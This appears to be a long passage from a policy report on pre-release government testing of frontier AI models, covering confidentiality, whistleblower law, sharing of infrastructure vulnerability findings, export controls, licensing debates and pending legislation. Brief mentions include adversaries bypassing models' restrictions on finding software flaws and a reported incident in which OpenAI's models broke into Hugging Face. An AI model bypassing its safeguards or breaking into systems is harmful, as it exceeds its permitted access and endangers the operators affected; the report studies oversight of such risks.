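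Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and can read most of the agency's records and interview its staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the halt to CAISI's reports and find out who gave the June instruction, what it covered and whether CAISI had any unfavourable reports ready at the time. The Energy Department's inspector general could examine a similar halt at a national laboratory. Inspectors general can recommend publication but cannot order it, and the president can remove one whose work is unwelcome. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

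Sometimes a finding reaches these people only because an employee reports it. Article 4.3 of NIST's consortium contract preserves protected whistleblowing despite the contract's confidentiality terms. A testing agreement needs a similar article, because an engineer who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may wrongly believe it forbids them to speak to an inspector general. The article should list whom each of the three groups of people working on the test may contact, since the law differs for each group.

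The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees, including CAISI's, when they reveal what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They may go to a journalist if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release. In Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. The Court held that only a statute could take away the protection, not the regulations the government relied on. An official's order not to publish would presumably not be enough either. But the Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so an employee who gave a journalist the developer's confidential details would be taking a much greater risk.

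The water-plant researchers work for a contractor, so the law gives them fewer choices. Section 4712 of title 41 of the United States Code protects them if they report a serious danger to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials and managers, but not if they go to the press.

Federal law gives the developer's engineers the least protection, because a CRADA probably does not make their employer a government contractor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap by protecting some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities.

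A model's low success rate on a simulation might not count as a specific danger. A whistleblower's case would be much stronger if the model had exploited a flaw in controllers that hundreds of real plants use and nobody had warned those plants. Even with a good case, a whistleblower may lose their job and spend years getting it back.

The table shows who could block the water-plant finding or bring it out.

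| Who | Can they block disclosure? | Can they disclose it or force disclosure? | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior agency officials | Yes, by telling staff not to publish | Yes, unless it is classified or legally protected | Their authority over the agency |
| Official with classification authority | Yes, if release could damage national security | Yes, by declassifying it | The 2009 classification order |
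| Laboratory director, or the Energy Department if a contractor runs the laboratory | Yes, for up to five years if the result is commercially sensitive | Yes, by declining to use that protection | The CRADA statute |
| Developer | In part, by removing agreed secrets or suing to stop a release | Yes, if the agreement lets it publish and the finding is unclassified | The agreement; trade-secret law; Chrysler v. Brown |
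| Member of the public | No | Yes, by making a request and suing if the agency refuses | FOIA |
| Federal judge | Yes, by upholding an exemption or the developer's objection | Yes, by ordering the agency to release records | FOIA; the law on reviewing agency decisions |
| Congressional committee | No | Yes, by subpoena, though the administration may resist | Congress's power to investigate |
| Inspector general | No | In part, by investigating and reporting | The Inspector General Act |
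| Federal employee | No | Yes, to Congress or an inspector general, and sometimes to the press | The Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Laboratory contractor's employee | No | Yes, to Congress, an inspector general and certain others, but not to the press | Section 4712 of title 41 |

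## Passing findings to infrastructure operators, software makers and allied governments

The engineer who filed a FOIA request for the water-plant report wanted to protect a plant. A private warning serves that purpose better than publication because it can go out on the day of the test and include the details a defender most needs. A public report appears weeks later and leaves out those details because attackers would read them too. Some findings are useful mainly to one recipient. Only the developer can repair a weak filter in its model, and usually only the manufacturer can correct the software in a controller, though an operator can disconnect the controller in the meantime.

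### Whose consent each transfer needs

If a model takes over a pump through a fault in the pump's controller, the test log will contain the model's output, which the agreement protects for the developer. It will also contain the laboratory's network layout and settings copied from the operator's diagrams. The fault is a fact about another company's product, and neither the developer, the laboratory nor the operator has a good claim to keep it secret. But if the agreement protects all the model's outputs without exception, the developer can argue that a fault its model described is confidential.

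The table assumes that the agreement has confidentiality terms but no rule on passing findings to others.

| Recipient | What it can use | Whose consent the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Failures of the model and its safeguards | The operator's, for anything taken from its diagrams |
| Controller's manufacturer | A way to reproduce the fault | The developer's for log extracts, and the operator's for its settings |
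| Operator that lent the diagrams | Advice on protecting its own plant | The developer's, for anything about the unreleased model |
| Other utilities | Protective steps, without the attack | The developer's and the operator's, if the advice reveals their information |
| Another federal agency | What the model can do, and to what kind of target | Often nobody's if CAISI holds the finding; probably the developer's if a contractor does |
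| Allied government | The same | The developer's, plus clearance from American officials if the finding is classified |

The laboratory can avoid needing most of these consents by having an engineer reproduce the fault without the model and write a new description. The agreement should still state that a fault in an outsider's product is nobody's proprietary information and that the laboratory may report it. The duty to warn victims of an incident does not cover a successful attack on the simulated plant.

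If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs will also contain a working attack on real equipment. The developer should promise not to use the attack or pass it on, and the parties should agree which of them will report the fault, so that the manufacturer does not receive conflicting accounts.

### Developers and federal agencies

CAISI's memoranda provide for sharing results confidentially with developers to improve safeguards and testing methods, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the developer decides what to do with the feedback. The slides also list a waiver of the terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the safeguards. They do not mention warnings to third parties, though the memoranda may provide for them.

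Developers may learn less from the classified cyber benchmark. Under the June order, officials share assessments "as appropriate", and Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that companies cannot demand them. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning what the model did in testing. A testing agreement should promise the developer an unclassified description of each serious failure wherever classification rules allow.

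CAISI's main channel for passing findings to the rest of the government is the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. The task force began in November 2024 with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members jointly build tests, assess risks and run attack exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024), so its researchers have colleagues on the task force who could take a finding to other agencies.

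One of the task force's goals, according to NIST slides, is to distribute findings to the government's national security community "for use in their mission space". For the NSA and the military, that mission includes attacking foreign networks. A developer that wants its test results used only for defence should ask for that limit in the agreement, though the government may well refuse.

TRAINS is less useful for protecting a town's water. Its members are government bodies, so utilities and controller manufacturers are not part of its discussions. The Environmental Protection Agency, which leads federal work on water system security, is not among the members NIST has named, though it may have joined since. A finding about a treatment plant could therefore reach the Pentagon well before it reaches any plant operator.

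### Allied governments

CAISI also has a memorandum with UK AISI, but the slides do not specify what the two may exchange about a particular developer's model. When both institutes test a model, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, neither depends much on the other's results. The White House later asked developers to keep new models from the British. Without access, UK AISI could learn about a new model only from the developer or from CAISI, which would generally need the developer's consent to share confidential results. The developer's agreement with CAISI could name UK AISI as a permitted recipient and list what it may receive, perhaps the success rates and the state of the safeguards but not the logs.

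Government laboratories can share testing methods more freely than findings because the methods need not contain any developer's secrets. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members of an international network of government institutes in San Diego to discuss good practice in automated evaluations, according to NIST.

A fault in a controller should take a different route. British waterworks may use the same equipment, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, can warn them. It works regularly with its American counterpart, CISA, and does not need to know which AI model found the fault. American export controls cover some attack software and technology, but they exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability.

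### Trusted partners and GOLD EAGLE

Under the June order, as published in the Federal Register, trusted partners get early access to a model but no right to the government's findings about it. A utility might therefore receive a model that can take over its plant and not learn that a laboratory has seen the model take over a similar plant. The developer could agree to send each partner the laboratory's one-page summary along with the model.

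The laboratory cannot easily warn the partners itself, because it may not know who they are. After the export-control order in June, the government initially restored access to Claude Mythos 5 only for partners that agencies had designated, and it did not publish their names or the selection criteria, according to Protect Democracy.

The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate". That might eventually help smaller utilities, but a utility with no security staff would benefit more from a short list of changes to make.

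The Treasury Department houses GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order tasks it with preventing duplicate scanning, checking reported flaws, deciding which to repair first and coordinating the distribution of patches.

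In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said GOLD EAGLE had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. It did not name the companies involved, explain who may see a report or claim any power to make a manufacturer repair its product. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful because AI models can find flaws faster than manufacturers can repair them, and a fault in a controller that hundreds of water plants use should be among the first to be repaired.

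Companies may still hesitate to report flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank that reports flaws to GOLD EAGLE could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A utility that reported a weakness in its plant would have similar reasons to worry.

### The law that protects those who share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the government cited against Protect Democracy's FOIA request, addresses much of that worry. It keeps shared technical information out of FOIA releases, protects companies that follow its procedures from lawsuits over the sharing, and restricts how regulators can use the information. A town's water service counts as a private entity under the act, so it gets the same protection as a company.

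For reports to the federal government, the act's protection from lawsuits generally depends on using the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a company should confirm that GOLD EAGLE's intake qualifies before sending anything to the Treasury. The act also leaves contracts in force, so a laboratory that has promised a developer secrecy cannot safely rely on the act to excuse it from that promise.

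Congress gave the act a ten-year life and has since extended it only for short periods. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It then lapsed for a few days until a funding law enacted on February 3 extended it to September 30. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, before the act could lapse again, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

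A longer renewal has wide support. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. The extension is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop CISA from doing things he considers a threat to free speech. The administration wants a renewal without conditions, and a senior official said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that without one "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

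If the act lapses again, information that companies have already shared under it stays protected. GOLD EAGLE could continue, since the act protects those who share information and does not create the clearinghouse, but companies' lawyers would probably tell them to send less. An operator could instead rely on a 2002 law on critical infrastructure information, which has no expiry date. That law shields qualifying voluntary reports to CISA from FOIA and state open-records laws, but does not offer the same general protection from lawsuits. A testing agreement should therefore contain its own permission to share, so that the laboratory's right to warn people does not depend on whether Congress renews the act.

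### The Pacific Northwest project

PNNL and Anthropic's work on a simulated water plant is one of the few documented projects in which a national laboratory and an AI developer have studied infrastructure together. It was designed to help defenders who learn of an attack from a written description and have to rebuild it before they can check whether a new defence stops it. Rebuilding an attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). A company that has paid for this has little incentive to share the details with others the same attackers might target.

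The laboratory's system, ALOHA, takes a plain-English description of an attack and uses Claude to rebuild it. ALOHA then runs the attack against a copy of the target that has no outside connection. The defenders change their protections and run the attack again. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for the water-plant test in summer 2025. Anthropic reported the laboratory's estimate that ALOHA did in three hours what would otherwise have taken several weeks.

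That is a large saving even if the estimate is generous. But neither organisation reported how many runs the researchers did, how often Claude failed or how long human experts took on the same task. The researchers also told Claude what to rebuild, so the result is weak evidence that it could have devised an attack on a water plant by itself. The model was already on sale, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation.

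The two organisations have described their contributions but have not published an agreement. PNNL paid for the research from its own generative AI programme and provided the expertise and the simulated plant. Anthropic provided access to Claude. PNNL also shared data with Anthropic for the company's article, and Anthropic's policy lead said the company uses such work in its safety processes. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could review PNNL's text, who owns ALOHA or whether any utility received the findings. PNNL's account appeared in January 2026, about six months after the test. By then, Sonnet 4 was no longer among Anthropic's most advanced models.

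SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that Loc Truong, who leads the ALOHA project, would like to release the tool as open-source software. His colleague Kristopher Willis was more cautious because the laboratory's commercialisation office has to approve a release, and Truong acknowledged that permission sometimes never comes. Some caution is reasonable, since a tool that rebuilds attacks would also help attackers. A laboratory starting a similar project could ask from the start for permission to give the tool to a limited group of utilities, which may be easier to get than permission to publish it.

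### A fault in another company's controller

Suppose that on day 12 of the water-plant test the model finds that a controller accepts commands from someone who has not logged in. The laboratory first has to check that the fault is real. An engineer repeats the attack by hand on a second controller with the manufacturer's recommended settings, because the model may only have exploited a mistake in the simulation. (The laboratory should also have read the controller's licence before buying it, since some licences forbid security testing.) If the fault is real, the agreement could set these deadlines:

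| Deadline | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | The developer's named contact | Notice of a possible fault, so that both sides can restrict access to the log |
| Day 14 | The manufacturer and CISA | The affected version, the effect and the steps to reproduce it |
| Day 14 | The plant operator | Whether its own controllers are affected, and how to protect them |
| Day 21 | Other American plants, through CISA, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Protective steps only |
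| Day 28 | The developer, and the officials who help choose trusted partners | Whether a repair exists |
| Day 59 | Everyone | A public advisory, unless CISA extends the deadline |

The laboratory can report a flaw to the manufacturer and CISA together through VINCE-NT, CISA's system for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. VINCE-NT opened on September 17, 2026, replacing a system that Carnegie Mellon University had hosted (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). To avoid managing two versions of the report, the laboratory should ask CISA to pass it to GOLD EAGLE.

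Day 59 is 45 days after the report to the manufacturer. CISA's policy allows it to publish a flaw after 45 days if the manufacturer does not respond, and to wait longer if the manufacturer is making progress. Water plants need some of that time because many can update a controller only during planned maintenance.

The earlier deadlines depend on the model's release. Trusted partners get the model after day 30, and anyone who has it may be able to find the same fault. Other plants therefore need the protective steps before then, even if the manufacturer has no repair ready. Waiting for signs that attackers know about the fault would be risky, because they can appear late. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that in the Mexican water-utility case, researchers recovered the evidence only in late February 2026, although the wider campaign had begun in December. If the public release is also due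 on day 30, the developer could block requests about that controller until a repair is available. Determined users may get round the block, but it should not delay the launch.

The developer may object that reporting a fault will reveal what its unreleased model can do. The laboratory can address most of this concern by writing that it found the fault during a security test, without mentioning the model. The developer should have one working day to remove its own secrets from the draft, but should not be able to block the report.

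The operator may worry that the manufacturer or the press will identify its plant, so it should be able to remove its name and settings from the findings before others see them. It may also want to warn neighbouring towns before the manufacturer has confirmed anything. The agreement could let it tell them what protective steps to take without describing the fault.

The laboratory might be reluctant to report a fault during the test, because its later results will be harder to compare if the manufacturer repairs the controller halfway through. It can avoid this problem by keeping an unrepaired controller for the remaining runs. A more serious problem arises if an intelligence agency wants to keep the fault secret so that it can use it against foreign targets. Federal agencies settle such questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.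 The charter generally exempts flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. The laboratory should therefore record that intention in the research plan, and the Energy Department should approve the plan before the first run.

If the three parties still disagree when a deadline arrives, the laboratory should send the report to the manufacturer and the operator, because both already have the faulty product and can start protecting people. But CISA should decide when to warn other plants, since nobody can recall a message sent to thousands of utilities. If there is evidence that attackers are already using the fault, any of the three should be free to call CISA at once. The expert who settles publication disputes has five days to rule, which is too long to wait before sending a warning, but the expert can decide afterwards whether the manufacturer may see extracts from the log.

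## What holds the parties to their agreement

The water-plant agreement now contains many deadlines, and each depends on the developer and the laboratory still wanting to work together when it arrives. A developer may lose interest after a bad result, and a government may change its policy after an election. The contract gives the other party some remedies, but the pressure that led developers to act in 2026 came mostly from outside their testing agreements.

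### Amending, leaving and suing

Articles 6.1 to 6.3 of NIST's consortium contract let the parties amend or renegotiate it and let either side leave on 30 days' notice. An easy exit suits a large research group, which gains little from an unwilling member and can carry on without that member.

The right to leave also affects amendments. A consortium member can refuse to sign an amendment NIST proposes, but NIST can then end the old agreement a month later. CAISI's renegotiation with OpenAI and Anthropic may have worked the same way. Under a non-binding memorandum, the party that needs the arrangement less can usually insist on its own terms.

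A 30-day notice period in a testing agreement does not fully protect the test. If the developer sees its model take over the plant on day 10 and gives notice that afternoon, the contract still lasts until day 40, well after the access window closes. But a developer that gives notice three weeks before day 1 leaves the laboratory only about nine days of testing. A developer can also stay in the agreement and cooperate badly, by answering questions late or taking the model offline for maintenance.

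The laboratory could sue, but a court would struggle to compensate it for its loss. American courts normally award money for a broken contract. The laboratory can prove what it spent on engineers and equipment, but nobody can put a dollar figure on failing to learn that a model can take over a water plant. A judge may instead order a party to do what it promised, but judges do this sparingly, and the case would probably last longer than the access window and perhaps longer than the model is in use.

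The developer has a better chance of enforcing the laboratory's promise to keep information secret. In Spectrum Sciences v. United States (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had broken a cooperative research and development agreement by disclosing a company's confidential information. Money is a reasonable remedy for a leak because a company can often show what business it lost and can still collect years later.

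The water-plant CRADA could reduce this imbalance. Neither side should be able to leave by notice between day 1 and day 30, except after a serious incident or under a legal order. A developer that withdraws anyway could owe a fixed sum for the laboratory's preparations. Courts will generally enforce such a sum if it is a fair estimate of the loss. The laboratory should also have the right to announce the date access ended. That right is probably the best deterrent, since a developer that withdrew on day 11 would have to explain what happened on day 10. The developer needs the same right, so that nobody blames it for releasing an untested model after an official stopped the test.

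### The June order and the export controls

The administration considered a compulsory scheme before it chose a voluntary one. In the spring Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, suggested that the government license models roughly as it approves medicines, according to CSIS. Others in the administration objected. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary framework and the shorter access window while some officials were pushing for a mandatory framework. Ryan Baasch, Hassett's colleague, pushed for a sentence ruling out licences.

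That sentence in the order of June 2 only prevents officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licensing scheme. In the text the White House published, a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. An agency with a suitable statute could therefore restrict a model without breaching the order.

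Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department did so. Its export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Fable 5 was the version open to the public. The bureau had apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. That company may have been Amazon, which had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

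Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly check their nationality. It could not restore them until July 1, 19 days later. Officials had not yet set up the voluntary testing procedure.

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress quotes the company as saying the government requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

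No known order required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government had also acted against Anthropic in February, when the Defense Department designated it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export controls.

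Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. The agreement did not prevent the controls, and probably no agreement could, since an agency generally cannot promise a company that it will not apply the law. There is no public sign that CAISI's own tests led to the June order, but a developer that worries its test results could lead to controls may show evaluators less. The water-plant agreement could require the laboratory to tell the developer before giving test results to a regulator, and to allow the developer two working days to reply, except in an emergency.

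### Pressure from the government as a customer

Tillipman, who studies government contracts, argues that federal purchasing can make the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The main developers already sell to the government and want to sell more, so an agency does not need a licensing law if it can prefer suppliers whose models have gone through the testing.

She describes three ways this could happen. Congress could write the preference into law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to keep a separate version for the government, so the rule changed the commercial market too. The president could also set a policy that officials turn into contract clauses. Or, without any general rule, an agency could award extra marks to bidders that took part in testing, and over time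 taking part could become a condition of the contract.

The second route already exists for another AI policy. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to avoid what he called "woke AI", and the budget office issued principles for applying the order. The Energy Department, which would approve the water-plant CRADA, then told its contracting officers to treat compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid. Its clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it could cover a developer that has no contract with the government. A June 2026 presidential memorandum goes further, directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies.

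These examples show that officials know how to use purchasing this way, but there is much less evidence that they have done so for model testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with the government's testers in 2024, almost two years before the order, and CSIS saw the new scheme as largely an extension of what the companies already did. The export controls also did not depend on Anthropic being a supplier, since the Commerce Department could have imposed them on a company that sold nothing to the government.

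Tillipman treats Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning to other developers about the consequences of defying a government customer, and it probably was one. But Anthropic did defy the Pentagon, and a court temporarily blocked both the designation and a government-wide ban on its products. Purchasing pressure can therefore fail when a company cares enough about the term in dispute.

Her historical examples also took a long time to become law. FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, began as guidance in 2011, and Congress did not make it law until 2022. Tillipman could fairly answer that suppliers treated it as compulsory long before then. Her argument seems more convincing as a forecast than as an explanation of why developers cooperated in 2026.

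A purchasing requirement would also do little to improve the quality of a test. A bidder could satisfy a rule that its model must have "participated in federal evaluation" by giving CAISI a filtered version for two days. An agency that wants more has to specify the version, the state of the safeguards and the length of access in its solicitation, where competitors can read them and object. The water-plant laboratory should keep its own purchases out of the discussion. If a manager hints that next year's software contract depends on the test, the developer has reason to doubt the laboratory's other promises.

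### The argument over licensing

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to their speed. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May 2026 without any statute requiring them, and it signed agreements with three more developers within a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Mark and Scher (2025) consider government approval of models a sound policy, but they worry in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies' required rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI. A voluntary arrangement may also produce better information, because an engineer who expects help with a weak filter will probably describe it more frankly than one who expects a ban.

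The export controls weakened the second argument more than the first, because after June 2026 a developer could no longer assume that a frank answer would lead only to advice.

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In some ways OpenAI was worse off than a licence applicant, who can normally read the standard, knows roughly when to expect a decision, and can appeal against a refusal. The article describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives one political party early access to a powerful model and refuses the other, or delays a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find such favouritism very hard to detect under secret rules.

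Companies can get little help from the courts in the meantime. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies ordinarily use to challenge an agency. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department exceeded its powers, but both are harder to win. By late June, some in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

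The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, so its main complaint is about procedure. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch, in which officials in effect decided when a company could sell its product. The term fits the testing less well, because nothing public shows that officials used the same pressure to dictate which version of a model evaluators received or how long they kept it.

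Those who favour a statute want Congress to settle both matters. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June order a useful framework to build on but regrets that Trump did not make it mandatory. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can require them at every company. Some developers agree, at least in principle. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone.

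A well-written law could benefit a developer considerably, because its competitors would face the same delay and the government would face a deadline. The Brennan Center points out that it is currently unclear what happens if the testers have not finished when the 30 days end. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would risk retaliation. Congress could provide that a model counts as approved if the government has not responded by the deadline.

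The Constitution would impose some of these protections. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme with adequate safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unsettled and would include free-speech protections regardless. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision from the censor and prompt review by a court. Both are at least as important for a model that stays on sale for a few months as they are for a film.

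Opponents of licensing reply that the largest companies would benefit from any such law. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading firms already gain from a scheme whose rules they help to write, and that making it mandatory would entrench them further. Because the costs are largely fixed, OpenAI can spare a team of engineers for a month of testing much more easily than a company with one model and 40 staff. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises another concern, warning that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the sudden removal of America's best models from foreign use had made its AI export programme irrelevant.

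Congress could answer part of this objection by exempting small developers, though a company just below the threshold would then have a reason to stay there. The foreign-competition argument is harder to answer, but it applies equally to the present arrangement, under which Anthropic and OpenAI lost weeks of sales without the rights that a licensing law might have given them. The case against a statute would be stronger if the administration gave up this kind of pressure, which already imposes much of the cost of licensing on developers.

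### Europe's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that the American agencies lack. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

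The act covers much of what an American agreement leaves to bargaining. Under article 78, the Commission and others who apply the act must protect trade secrets. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, so a European water company might learn no more from a compulsory evaluation than an American one learns from a voluntary test.

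These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. They are less useful before a model's release, because the act mainly regulates models already on the European market. A company could launch in the United States first, and the Commission might then have no model to evaluate for months. The code of practice sets a minimum testing period only for developers that sign it, so early access is partly voluntary even in Europe.

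### The bills in Congress

The first FRONTIER Act appeared on July 23, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill would also have replaced some state laws with national standards. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and Congresswoman Erin Houchin said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

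Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, have joined it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

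| Measure | Who tests the model | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Law, with these powers in use since August 2 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, with no Republican formally on the new version |
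| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

The SAFE AI draft would give evaluators the most power. They could test a model before the developer used it, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain ability. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. If that liability covered models under test, a developer might have to pay for an accident caused by a laboratory's open internet connection. The developer would then want the laboratory to cover the loss, but the usual limits on federal indemnities would make that difficult.

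Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on who tests and who can stop a release. Confidentiality, publication and appeal have received less discussion, although they matter just as much to anyone negotiating a test. Where a bill sets no special rules, existing law would apply differently to the three schemes.

The Trade Secrets Act would cover the SAFE AI Act's evaluators if they were federal employees, but it normally would not cover a private verifier's staff, so FRONTIER and MONITOR would need their own secrecy rules. The public could use FOIA to request a government evaluator's report, subject to the usual exemptions, but not files held only by a private verifier. FOIA also would not require anyone to publish a result by release day. The July version of FRONTIER required developers to publish transparency reports, but these would not replace the evaluator's findings.

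The Administrative Procedure Act would generally let a developer challenge a final decision to block its model in court, which is more recourse than Anthropic had against the export controls. An ordinary lawsuit could still take longer than the model's commercial life, so a useful bill would set deadlines for both the court and the regulator.

None of the three is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress and it may be more receptive, but President Trump could veto any bill it passes. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but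 most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress enacted it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

The administration is acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

A CRADA that covers a series of models could easily still be in force when a new law takes effect. The water-plant agreement should therefore let any compulsory access terms replace its own weaker ones and keep its other terms in force. Those other terms would still be needed, because a law that puts evaluators inside AI companies would not give the laboratory permission to use the operator's diagrams or stop the developer from training on the logs.
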